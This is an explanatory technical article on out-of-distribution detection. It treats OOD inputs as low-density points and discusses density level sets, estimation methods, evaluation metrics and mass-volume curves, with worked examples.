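# Out-of-distribution inputs as low-density regions: density level sets and the outlier scores that stand in for a density

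## What does it mean to define an out-of-distribution input by low density?

A machine-learning model learns from a finite set of examples, but once in use it receives inputs from unvetted sources. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input belongs with the data the model learned from, called the in-distribution data. Statisticians have studied closely related tasks since the nineteenth century, under the names of outlier, anomaly and novelty detection, and a common formal definition of an OOD input comes from that work.

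Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is useful because most models return an answer whether or not they have any basis for one. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a cat and may well label it as a traffic sign. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) mentions a known failure of news summarisers, in which a model trained on BBC articles receives one from CNN and returns "All images are copyrighted". The stakes are higher for a self-driving car in unfamiliar driving conditions or a medical-image classifier moved to a hospital with different protocols, both motivating examples in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). A detector that flags such inputs lets the system withhold its output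 or call in a person.

### Density and the level ε

The probability density p(x) of the in-distribution data at a point x is the probability per unit of volume in the immediate neighbourhood of x. Volume here means length in one dimension, area in two, and the corresponding quantity (Lebesgue measure) in more. A 32-by-32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, so its density is probability per unit of 3,072-dimensional volume.

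Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so unlike a probability, it can exceed one. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1. A total probability of 1 is spread over a length of 0.1, so the density is 10 throughout the interval, and the chance of landing in a given stretch of length 0.01 is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. With continuous data, every exact input has probability zero, even the most ordinary one, so the definition compares inputs by density, which measures how concentrated probability is around each input.

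The idea of using density to spot unfamiliar inputs to a neural network goes back to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop treated novel input data as a major potential source of error in deployed networks, and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, credit Bishop with the rule that became standard: accept the points whose density exceeds a threshold and treat the rest as outliers. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, put the rule into general form, and Hofmann and colleagues restate it for OOD detection:

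x is out-of-distribution if p(x) < ε, where ε ≥ 0 is a chosen density level.

The points that remain, those with density at or above ε, form a density level set.

The two versions differ slightly: Ruff and colleagues use the weak inequality, p(x) ≤ ε, and Hofmann and colleagues use the strict one, p(x) < ε. Both allow ε = 0. At that level the strict version makes nothing OOD, because no density is negative, while the weak version makes everything outside the support (the region where the density is positive) OOD. At positive levels, the versions disagree only about points whose density is exactly ε. If the density varies smoothly, those points usually form a thin boundary with no volume, so the choice of inequality is harmless. The choice matters where the density is flat. The measurement between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that range, so setting ε = 10 makes every possible reading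 OOD under the weak inequality and none of them under the strict one.

A bare value of ε is hard to interpret, since it depends on the units and the number of dimensions. The usual practice is to fix the share of in-distribution data that may fall outside the level set, written α, and let that determine ε. For a random in-distribution input X,

α = P(p(X) < ε).

Raising ε can only shrink the level set or leave it unchanged, so α never falls. To leave 5% of the probability outside, one looks for the highest ε whose level set still holds 95%.

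### Why the level set is the smallest region

Fixing α alone does not determine which inputs to reject. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions hold 95% of the probability of a standard normal distribution. One odd example leaves out a narrow interval in the middle of the bell curve and keeps both tails. The density level set stands out because no region with as much probability has a smaller volume.

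An exchange argument shows why. Let C be the level set at some ε > 0, holding exactly 1 − α of the probability, and let A be any other region that holds at least as much. The part they share counts equally for both, so set it aside. Every point that belongs to C alone has density of at least ε, and every point that belongs to A alone has density below ε. Since A holds at least as much probability as C overall, the A-only part must hold at least as much as the C-only part. Packing that probability into thinner territory takes more room:

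volume(A only) ≥ P(A only)/ε ≥ P(C only)/ε ≥ volume(C only).

Adding the shared part back gives the result. *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions* (O'Neill, 2022) proves the one-dimensional case by the same comparison in reverse, showing that a region no larger than the level set cannot hold more probability than the level set.

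The standard normal distribution illustrates the exchange. At α = 0.05, the level set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. The density at both ends is 0.0584, so ε = 0.0584. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also holds 95% of the probability, with about 4% to its left and 1% to its right, but its length is 4.08. It leaves out the strip between −1.96 and −1.75, where the density rises from 0.0584 to 0.0863, and adds the strip between 1.96 and 2.33, where the density falls from 0.0584 to 0.0264. Each strip holds about 1.5% of the probability, but the omitted strip is 0.21 long and the added strip is 0.37 long, so the interval is 0.16 longer than the level set.

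Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, gives an exact formula for how much larger a region is than the level set. The extra volume is the extra probability the region holds, divided by ε, plus a non-negative term that comes only from points on the wrong side of the level. In the example, both intervals hold 95% of the probability, so the first term is zero and the whole 0.16 comes from misplaced points, with about 0.11 from the low-density strip the interval wrongly includes and 0.05 from the denser strip it leaves out.

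The result requires the level set to hold exactly 1 − α, and a flat density can prevent that. As O'Neill notes, the probability inside the level set jumps when the level passes a flat stretch. The measurement between 0 and 0.1 is the extreme case because its density is 10 throughout. The level set is the entire interval for any level up to 10 and empty above that, so no level leaves 5% outside. Many regions of length 0.095 hold 95% and tie for smallest, and density can't be used to choose between them. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) states assumptions under which the smallest region with a given probability is unique, apart from differences of zero volume, and coincides with a density level set.

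The accepted region should be small because a foreign input that falls inside it goes unnoticed. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) treats the problem as a statistical test with false-alarm rate α, in which the smallest region gives the greatest power to detect outliers. This holds if outliers are spread uniformly over the space of possible inputs, since the share of them that is accepted is then proportional to the region's volume. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the point to Bishop and explain it in terms of ranking. The best possible ranking orders inputs by the outlier density divided by the in-distribution density p(x). If the outlier density is constant, ranking inputs from the highest ratio to the lowest is the same as ranking them from the lowest p(x)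 to the highest.

This optimality depends on assuming that outliers, which the detector has never seen, are uniformly distributed. That is a default for when nothing is known about where outliers will occur. Ruff and colleagues observe that several classic methods implicitly make this assumption, and that a better-informed one can work better if it is accurate, for instance when industrial machines break down in a few typical ways. The uniform assumption also requires a bounded input space, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite volume.

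### Choosing how much to leave outside

A smallest region is useful only if it is small. Ruff and colleagues' concentration assumption is that, for some density level ε, the region where the density exceeds ε is non-empty, bounded and small in volume compared with the space around it. The support itself can be unbounded. For example, a normal distribution has positive density along the entire line, but 95% of its probability lies in an interval 3.92 standard deviations long. The assumption also does not restrict the outliers, which may be scattered without limit.

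The concentration assumption does not determine α, which still has to be chosen. A larger α means a tighter region, which catches more outliers and rejects more legitimate inputs. For the standard normal, going from α = 0.05 to α = 0.01 widens the accepted interval from ±1.96 to ±2.58. On a stream of 100,000 ordinary readings a day, this cuts the expected false alarms from 5,000 to 1,000, but a reading of 2.3 from a faulty sensor is now accepted. Ruff and colleagues suggest a large α where missed anomalies have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, and a smaller one for monitoring tasks that would otherwise produce more alarms than operators can handle. They also note that training data often contain a few unnoticed outliers, and that a larger α makes the detector less sensitive to them because the tighter region tends to exclude them.

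The false-alarm rate equals α by construction, but the rate of missed outliers depends on where the outliers lie, which the in-distribution density does not determine. With the same density and the same α, a detector can miss 1% of the outliers in one application and nearly all of them in another.

### Three other meanings of out-of-distribution

Under this definition, some inputs from the training distribution count as out-of-distribution. With α = 0.05, one in twenty inputs from that distribution has a density below ε. Many researchers would not use the term this way, and it has at least three other meanings.

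Yoon and colleagues count an input as OOD only if it lies outside the support, so that the in-distribution source could never have produced it. This is the weak inequality at ε = 0, and it never labels a legitimate input as OOD. But many convenient distributions have positive density everywhere. Under a normal distribution, for example, a reading forty standard deviations from the mean would still count as in-distribution.

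In another usage, an input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines the task this way and lets the meaning of "distribution" depend on the application. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the same definition and distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection, because an input in a low-density region need not indicate a change of distribution. However, it may be impossible to tell from an input which distribution it came from, since two distributions can produce the same image. When their supports overlap, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* notes, no detector can in general separate them without error.

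Image classification mostly uses another definition, in which an input is OOD if it belongs to a class absent from training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a car image submitted to an animal classifier. The definition is appealing because the classifier has no correct label for the car. A cartoon of a known animal is a harder case because only its style is new. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term OOD for new classes, while others extend it to changes of style, context or domain.

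A single photograph can be OOD under some of these meanings and in-distribution under others. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs was trained on pictures from veterinary clinics. The clinics saw a few LaPerms, a rare, curly-coated breed of cat, but pictures of them have density below ε. The classifier then receives a LaPerm photograph from a cat show's website. The photograph is OOD by low density, and also by origin, because a cat show is a different source. It is in-distribution by class, because it shows a cat, and it is within the support, because the clinics could have produced such a picture. If the identical photograph had come from one of the clinics, only its status by origin would change.

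Ruff and colleagues, who give the LaPerm example, acknowledge these distinctions but set them aside because the methods for finding low-density points are essentially the same in each case. That is reasonable for building a detector. The low-density definition is also practical because it applies to a single input and refers only to the in-distribution data, so it needs no list of classes or description of the foreign source. But the distinctions matter when someone evaluates the detector. People who build benchmarks label test inputs OOD because they consider the dataset or class foreign, without checking p(x). A detector that flags the clinic's LaPerm follows the low-density definition correctly, but the benchmark counts the flag as a false alarm.

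### Scores and how researchers grade them

Since the density is almost never known, detectors use a stand-in, an outlier score s(x), which is a single number for each input. Many detectors first pass the input through an encoder, a network that turns it into a vector, and compute the score from that vector. In the convention used here, the detector flags x as OOD when s(x) is below a threshold γ. Hofmann and colleagues say that such a score should ideally preserve the order in which the density ranks inputs. One usually sets γ so that 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs pass, which carries the choice α = 0.05 over from densities to scores.

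Papers mostly report results using two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it requires no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

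FPR95 and AUROC can both be calculated for the standard normal, with the true density as the score and outliers drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. The accepted interval has length 3.92 out of 20, so FPR95 is 19.6%. The lopsided interval from −1.75 to 2.33 is longer and would accept 20.4% of the outliers. The AUROC is about 0.92. No detector can do better against these outliers, and the AUROC is below 1 only because some of them land among the ordinary data.

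AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Hofmann and colleagues tested several scores on a summariser of BBC news, with texts from other sources as the OOD inputs. On Reddit posts, a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples reached an AUROC of 94.5%, but its FPR95 was 51.3%, meaning that it accepted about half of the posts at the usual threshold. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training mean relative to the spread of the data, reached an AUROC of 98.6% and an FPR95 of 2.4% on the same posts. On CNN articles, which are much closer to BBC news, its AUROC fell to 69.0% and its FPR95 rose to 92.2%. Both measures therefore depend on the set of outliers as well as on the detector.

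Comparing such figures across papers requires care because conventions vary. A high score means in-distribution for Hofmann and colleagues and in the scores that Li and colleagues review, but anomalous for Ruff and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues. Reading a score in the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 0.92 into 0.08. The meaning of "positive" also varies. In FPR95 as defined above, the positives are in-distribution inputs, so a false positive is a missed outlier, whereas in much of the anomaly-detection literature the positives are anomalies and a false positive is a false alarm. In *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, α is the probability inside the region, so a value of 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 here.

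## Why is the in-distribution density unknown in practice?

The low-density definition relies on the density p(x), which developers rarely know. They usually have only a finite sample from the distribution, perhaps thousands or millions of inputs. Ruff and colleagues note that people know the true distribution in only a few applications, such as when a law of physics fixes it, because most data come from processes too complex to write down. For example, no formula exists for the density of photographs taken in veterinary clinics. Detectors therefore usually have to rely on an estimate of p(x), which depends on the sample and on what the developer assumes about the density between and beyond the sample points.

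### Plug-in estimation

The most direct approach is to compute an estimate p̂ of the density from the sample and treat it as the true density. Statisticians call the resulting set a plug-in estimator of the level set. One chooses the level so that p̂ is below it at a share α of the sample points. With 10,000 points and α = 0.05, the 500 points with the lowest p̂ are outside the set.

A common choice for p̂ is the kernel density estimator, which puts a small bump on every sample point and averages the bumps:

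p̂(x) = (1/(n·hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here n is the number of sample points, d is the number of dimensions, K is the shape of the bump, and h, the bandwidth, is its width. Narrow bumps leave spikes at the sample points and almost nothing between them, while wide bumps merge separate clusters. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2019), in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, point out that the estimate depends heavily on h, and that research on level sets has mostly neglected how to choose h.

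How quickly does the plug-in set approach the true level set as the sample grows? Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, give an answer that depends on the dimension d, on the smoothness β of the density near the level, and on an exponent, written κ below, for how sharply the density crosses the level. The exponent limits how much volume lies close to the level. For small δ,

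volume of {x : 0 < |p(x) − ε| < δ} ≤ C·δ^κ,

where C is a constant. If the density crosses ε at a steady slope, halving δ halves the volume of this strip, so κ = 1. If the density flattens out as it crosses, like a cubic curve at its inflection point, the strip shrinks only as δ^(1/3), so κ = 1/3. More points then have a density so close to ε that a small estimation error puts them on the wrong side.

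Rigollet and Vert prove that, with a well-chosen bandwidth, the expected volume of misplaced points shrinks at least as fast as (n/log n)^(−κβ/(2β+d)) if κ·min(β, 1) ≤ 1. If each misplaced point is weighted by how far its density is from ε, the rate improves to n^(−(1+κ)β/(2β+d)), because most misplaced points have densities close to ε. They also prove that no other estimator has a better worst-case rate when κβ ≤ 1. Cadre, in *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets*, derives an exact limit for smooth densities with a non-zero slope at the level. In that limit, the misplaced volume is proportional to the inverse of the slope integrated along the boundary, so halving the slope along the whole boundary doubles the misplaced volume.

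The estimate therefore has to be accurate only near the level. Elsewhere it just has to be on the same side of ε as the true density. A flat stretch exactly at the level is still a problem, as it was for the measurement spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. An estimate that is even slightly too high accepts the whole stretch, and one that is even slightly too low rejects it. Rigollet and Vert handle such cases by shifting the cut slightly up or down, depending on whether points exactly at the level should count as inside. Their rates apply only to positive levels, so they do not cover the version of the definition in which an input is OOD only outside the support.

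### The cost of dimension

The factor β/(2β + d) in these exponents comes from the density estimate, whose error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)). This error has two sources. Averaging over a neighbourhood of width h blurs the density by about h^β. The neighbourhood also contains only about n·hᵈ sample points, so the count fluctuates by a relative amount of about 1/√(n·hᵈ). A smaller h reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives the rate.

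If β = 2, which roughly means that the density has bounded curvature, then to halve the error, h must shrink by a factor of √2 and the smaller neighbourhood must hold four times as many points. In one dimension, that takes 4 × √2, or about 5.7, times as much data. In a hundred dimensions, the neighbourhood's volume shrinks by a factor of 2^50, so halving the error takes 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15, times as much data. For a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, the factor is 2^1538.

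This is the curse of dimensionality. *Confidence Bands for the Gradient Lines of a Density Function* (2026) notes that it comes from assuming only smoothness. Stronger assumptions avoid it. For example, if the data are known to follow a normal distribution, only the mean and covariances need estimating, and halving their error takes four times as much data in any dimension. Deep generative models, neural networks trained to model a whole distribution, also rely on structure beyond smoothness.

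If the assumed structure is wrong, more data will not correct it. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with a single normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to data with few values near zero. The best fit has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the model's density is highest at zero, a value highly atypical of the data.

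Kernel density estimates already do badly in moderate dimensions. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) compared several detectors on 10- and 12-dimensional problems. They also tried a kernel density estimator but left out its results because they were substantially worse than the others in every case.

### Regions with no data

Low-density regions are the hardest part of the density to estimate, because few sample points fall there. In a region expected to contain 100 points, the count is typically off by about 10, or 10%. A region with a probability of 1/10,000 contains one point on average in a sample of 10,000, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A sample needs about 30,000 points to have a 95% chance of including at least one from that region.

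Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves remark that areas where the density is close to zero are usually of little practical interest, since points hardly ever fall there. These areas matter a great deal in OOD detection because out-of-distribution inputs can fall there even though in-distribution inputs rarely do.

The absence of training examples in a region does not establish that its density is below ε, which is all we would need to know. A region with a probability of 1/10,000 can be large and sparse or small and dense. Suppose that 5% of a clinic's photographs belong to 500 rare kinds, each with a probability of 1/10,000. A training set of 10,000 photographs will miss about 184 of these kinds, which together make up 1.8% of future inputs. The training set contains no photographs of a missed kind, whether they are nearly identical or varied, but if they are nearly identical, their density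 may be well above ε.

One way to compensate is to assume that the outer parts of a distribution have a regular form. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) takes this approach from extreme-value theory. It estimates a smallest region for the directions in which the most extreme observations lie, with a guarantee on the error. The guarantee depends on the assumed regularity, which is hardest to check where data are scarce.

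### A good fit can hide a bad ranking

Developers usually judge a density model by its average log-likelihood, the mean of log p̂(x) over held-out in-distribution data. A model can score almost perfectly and still assign a higher density to out-of-distribution inputs than to any in-distribution input.

Suppose the model's density is q = 0.99p + 0.01r, where p is the true density and r is any other density. Since r is never negative, q(x) is at least 0.99p(x) everywhere, and therefore

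log q(x) ≥ log p(x) + log 0.99 ≈ log p(x) − 0.01.

The average log-likelihood of q is at most about 0.01 nats below that of the true density, whatever r is. Let p be uniform over a cube with sides of length 1 in a hundred dimensions, so its density is 1, and let r be uniform over a separate cube with sides of length 0.9. The smaller cube has volume 0.9^100, so r is about 37,600 there. This makes q about 376 in the smaller cube, compared with 0.99 in the larger one. With q as the score, every input from the smaller cube ranks above every input from the larger one, so the AUROC for detecting inputs from the smaller cube is 0.

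*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives a more extreme version, credited to van den Oord and Dambre. A model that draws 99% of its samples from white noise and 1% from an excellent model loses at most log 100, or about 4.61, nats of log-likelihood compared with the excellent model alone. For 32-by-32 images, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. A loss of 0.01 nats would be even harder to notice, because nobody knows the average log-likelihood of the true density, which is the highest any model can reach.

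More held-out data would not reveal the fault, because held-out inputs also come from p and never land in the foreign cube. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* makes this point about choosing between models. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) adds that many density models are plausible for the same training data and that fitting only the most likely one hides this uncertainty, which it proposes to capture with Bayesian inference. The concern is practical, since *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that several types of model assigned higher density to a foreign image collection than to their own training data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that densities at OOD locations can be inaccurate even in models that rank such images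 lower.

### Data without an ordinary density

Some data have no ordinary density to estimate. Ruff and colleagues use a toy example in which the normal data lie on two curves in a plane. The curves contain all the probability but have zero area, so the probability per unit of area on them is not finite. The same happens whenever data lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Images may be close to this case if a few factors, such as pose and lighting, determine thousands of pixel values.

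Adding a little random noise to the data restores a density, as Ruff and colleagues do in their example, but the ranking of points by density can then depend on the amount of noise. Suppose half the data lie on a straight line 100 units long and the other half are spread evenly over a distant patch of area 1. The density in the middle of the patch is 0.5. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.01, the density on the line is about 0.2, so the line ranks below the patch. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 raises the line's density to about 2, so the line ranks above the patch.

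One could instead measure probability per unit of length along the line. That gives a proper density on the line but none for points off it, including any out-of-distribution inputs there. It also requires knowing where the line is.

Text also has no ordinary density, because it is a sequence of discrete symbols. Each sequence has its own probability, and there is no volume to divide by. The definition still works if we count sequences instead of measuring volume, and the level set becomes the smallest collection of sequences with a given total probability. But the probability of a sequence is a product with one factor per symbol. If each factor is 0.1, a sequence of ten symbols has probability 10^−10 and a sequence of a hundred has probability 10^−100. A single level ε would therefore reject long texts largely because they are long. Steinwart and colleagues let the user choose the reference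 measure that replaces volume, and note that this flexibility is important for categorical data.

### Aiming at one level set

A detector with a fixed α requires only one level set. Knowing the density is equivalent to knowing every level set and its level, because the density at x is the highest level whose set contains x. Ruff and colleagues conclude that density estimation generally requires the most data of any approach, because it amounts to estimating the entire family of level sets.

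Several methods therefore look for a single region directly. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* describes the procedure for minimum-volume sets, which estimates a region's unknown probability by the share of sample points inside it, then searches a chosen collection of regions for the smallest one that holds enough points. The collection has to be limited, because otherwise the search would return just the set of sample points, which contains the whole sample and has no volume.

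Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, show what such a search can guarantee from a finite sample. They choose the smallest region in the collection that contains at least a share 1 − α − φ of the sample, where φ is a tolerance for sampling error. With high probability, this region has a true probability of at least 1 − α − 2φ and is no larger than the smallest region in the collection whose true probability is at least 1 − α. The tolerance depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points from which its regions can pick out every possible subset. For boxes in d dimensions with sides parallel to the axes, the VC dimension is 2d, so the sample needed for a given tolerance does not grow exponentially with d. With α = 0.05, a sample of 100 million and 95% confidence, Scott and Nowak's formula guarantees that the chosen box has a true probability of at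 least 92.8% in 10 dimensions and 88.1% in 100.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the other regions in the collection. For a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, the level set that holds 95% of the probability is a ball, and the smallest box that holds as much has about 10^19 times its volume. A richer collection contains better regions but needs more data. Under weak assumptions about shape, the exponent in the error bound again depends on the dimension. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves assume only a relaxed form of convexity for the level set, and their bound still shrinks more slowly with sample size in higher dimensions.

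Computation is a further obstacle. According to *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025), even when the target is a ball, the best known efficient algorithms return an ellipsoid whose volume is guaranteed only to be within a factor of roughly e^√d of the smallest ball's, ignoring logarithmic terms in the exponent.

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) is a more practical method. Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, designed it to find a simple region such that the probability of falling outside is at most a chosen value ν, which plays the role of α. It learns a function

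f(x) = Σ aᵢ·k(xᵢ, x) − b

and accepts x when f(x) is positive. The kernel k measures the similarity between x and a training point, and the weights aᵢ are non-negative, sum to 1 and cannot exceed 1/(νn). At ν = 1 every weight must equal 1/n, and with a bell-shaped kernel the sum is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. At smaller ν, most weights can be zero, so the function may depend on only a few training points. Scott and Nowak cite a later proof, by Vert and Vert, that the one-class SVM converges to a density level set under suitable conditions.

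Steinwart and colleagues turn the problem into ordinary classification. They label the training data +1, draw artificial points from a known reference distribution, such as a uniform one, and label those −1. Let h(x) be the density of the data relative to the reference. If the two groups have weights 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), the probability that a point at x has the label +1 is

h(x) / (h(x) + ε),

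which exceeds 1/2 exactly when h(x) > ε. The best possible classifier therefore accepts the level set, and no density estimate is needed. (A reference sample can also be read as a background distribution.)

This approach can also test a detector without real outliers. The weighted classification error is (A + εV)/(1 + ε), where A is the share of ordinary inputs the detector rejects and V is the share of the reference distribution it accepts. Both can be measured on fresh samples. Steinwart and colleagues used this error to compare detectors on 11,664 hourly records of one computer's network traffic, each with 12 features. Their classifier and a mixture of normal distributions had nearly identical errors, and both did much better than the one-class SVM and a single normal distribution at almost all levels. They caution that the test may disadvantage the one-class SVM because that method does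 not use a reference distribution.

The test becomes less informative as the accepted region shrinks. Some regions in the traffic experiment covered about a hundred-thousandth of the reference distribution or less, so on average at most about one of the 100,000 reference points in the test set would fall inside. In thousands of dimensions, uniformly drawn points would almost never come near the data, and a classifier could separate them from the data with a very loose boundary.

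Direct methods are not always better than plug-in estimation. Rigollet and Vert argue that comparisons favouring direct methods often rest on different assumptions for the two approaches, and that plug-in estimators can also converge quickly if the density is smooth near the level. Plug-in estimation also needs only one fit for all values of α, whereas a direct method generally has to run again for each new α.

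### Contaminated training data

All these methods assume that the sample comes from the in-distribution data alone. In practice, it may include anomalies that nobody noticed, for instance because a machine had already begun to fail while engineers were recording its normal operation. Ruff and colleagues model this as a mixture in which a share η of the sample comes from an anomaly distribution with density r:

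p_sample(x) = (1 − η)·p(x) + η·r(x).

This has the same form as the mixture that defeated the log-likelihood test, but here even a perfect density estimate converges to the mixture.

The damage depends on where the anomalies lie. If they are spread evenly over the whole input space, r is constant and the mixture ranks inputs exactly as p does. Clustered anomalies are more harmful. Suppose ordinary sensor readings follow a standard normal distribution, but in 1% of the records the sensor has jammed and returns values within 0.005 of 4. The jammed readings have a density of about 1, while the most common genuine readings have a density of about 0.4, so the jammed readings rank as the most typical. Raising α helps against scattered anomalies but not here, because the densest points are the last to leave the level set.

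Collecting more data from the same source does not remove the error caused by corrupted records. *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes* (2025) shows that the best achievable worst-case squared error is, up to constants, the larger of a sampling term and a term proportional to the share of corrupted records. A larger sample reduces only the sampling term. Reducing the other term requires removing corrupted records, and Ruff and colleagues note that training sets in which every example has been confidently verified as normal are rare.

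## What must an outlier score keep from the density?

A detector with a threshold uses its score only to rank inputs and split the ranking at one point. If the ranking matches that of p(x), every split produces a density level set, whatever the score's values. Hofmann and colleagues ask that a score preserve the density ranking, so they do not require it to be a density. Ruff and colleagues point out that many detectors model a strictly increasing transform of the density, such as its logarithm, which ranks inputs as the density does.

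For the standard normal distribution, log p(x) and −x² are both transforms of this kind:

| x | p(x) | log p(x) | −x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3989 | −0.92 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2420 | −1.42 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | −2.92 | −4 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | −5.42 | −9 |
| 1.96 (threshold) | 0.0584 | −2.84 | −3.84 |

The values in every column fall from x = 0 to x = 3, so the three scores put the four readings in the same order, but the spacing differs a lot. Between x = 2 and x = 3, the density drops by 0.05, less than a third of its drop between x = 0 and x = 1, while −x² drops by 5, five times its drop between x = 0 and x = 1. The spacing doesn't affect which inputs the detector flags, as long as we apply the same transform to the threshold.

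The last row gives the thresholds that accept 95% of the data. A reading of 2.1 has a density of 0.044, a log-density of −3.12 and a −x² of −4.41, so it falls below the threshold in each column. In general, if s(x) = T(p(x)) and T is strictly increasing, then s(x) ≥ T(ε) exactly when p(x) ≥ ε.

### Measuring a ranking by the size of its regions

Clémençon and Thomas, in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, introduced a way to measure how well a score ranks inputs when no outliers are available. For each probability m between 0 and 1, take the region of highest-scoring inputs that holds a share m of the in-distribution data, and record its volume:

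V(m) = volume of {x : s(x) ≥ γ}, with γ chosen so that P(s(X) ≥ γ) = m.

The plot of V against m is the score's mass-volume curve, and a lower curve is better. A strictly increasing transform of the score doesn't change the curve, because the regions stay the same.

With the true density as the score, the curve for the standard normal is V(m) = 2Φ⁻¹((1 + m)/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function. The length is 1.35 at m = 0.5, 3.92 at m = 0.95 and 5.15 at m = 0.99. The curve steepens because each further bit of probability comes from a region of lower density. Clémençon and Thomas show that, when the distribution of p(X) is regular enough, the curve's slope at m is 1/ε, where ε is the density level whose level set leaves probability 1 − m outside. At m = 0.95 the slope is 1/0.0584, or about 17, so raising m to 0.96 adds at least 0.17 to the length.

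The score −|x − 1| ranks readings by how close they are to 1 instead of 0. It gives a reading of 3 a higher score (−2) than a reading of −1.5 (−2.5), although the density at −1.5 is 29 times the density at 3. Its 95% region runs from −1.65 to 3.65, a length of 5.29. The lengths at m = 0.5 and m = 0.99 are 2.10 and 6.65, so this score is worse at both low and high values of m.

Compared with the level set, the region from −1.65 to 3.65 leaves out a strip 0.31 long on the left and adds a strip 1.69 long on the right. Each strip holds about 2.5% of the data. The region is 1.37 longer than the level set. Ohn calls this excess the shape loss, which is a region's volume minus the volume of the smallest region that holds the same probability. It is zero only if the region is a density level set, apart from differences of zero volume. Changing the threshold cannot remove the loss here, because every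 region this score can produce is centred on 1.

When the input space is bounded, the area under the mass-volume curve has a direct link to AUROC. Take a random in-distribution input X and outliers drawn uniformly over the space. The outliers that outrank X are those that land in the region where the score exceeds s(X), so their share is that region's volume divided by the volume of the whole space. Averaging over X gives

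AUROC = 1 − (area under the mass-volume curve)/(volume of the space).

For outliers between −10 and 10, the area is 1.60 with the true density as the score, which gives the AUROC of 0.92 found earlier. With −|x − 1|, the area is 2.33 and the AUROC is 0.88.

In *Learning to Rank Anomalies*, Limnios, Noiry and Clémençon (2021) use this link to train a score. They mix the in-distribution sample with artificial uniform points, rank the pool, and look for the score that maximises the sum of the in-distribution ranks. This sum is the rank-sum statistic, and maximising it minimises the estimated area under the curve. They also allow a non-decreasing weighting of the ranks, so a developer can emphasise one part of the ordering.

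### The scores with the lowest curve

Which scores have the lowest possible curve at every m? Clémençon and Thomas answer this under two assumptions: the density is bounded, and it has no flat parts, meaning that P(p(X) = t) = 0 for every t > 0. They prove that a score is optimal exactly when it meets two conditions, each of which may fail on a set of zero volume:

1. On the support, s(x) = T(p(x)) for some strictly increasing function T.
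2. Outside the support, s(x) is so low that an in-distribution input has probability zero of scoring at or below it.

Density level sets are the smallest regions that contain a given probability mass, so a score whose regions are the level sets has the lowest mass-volume curve. If the density has no flat parts, each smallest region is unique up to a set of zero volume, so an optimal score must have the level sets as its regions. As these nested regions shrink, inputs drop out in order of increasing density, so an optimal score must rank inputs in the same order as the density.

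An outlier score does not need to keep the density's levels. Clémençon and Thomas note that one optimal score for x is the share of level sets, taken over all values of m, that contain x. This equals the share of in-distribution inputs whose density is at most p(x). For the standard normal, the score is 1 at x = 0, 0.317 at x = 1, 0.046 at x = 2 and 0.003 at x = 3.

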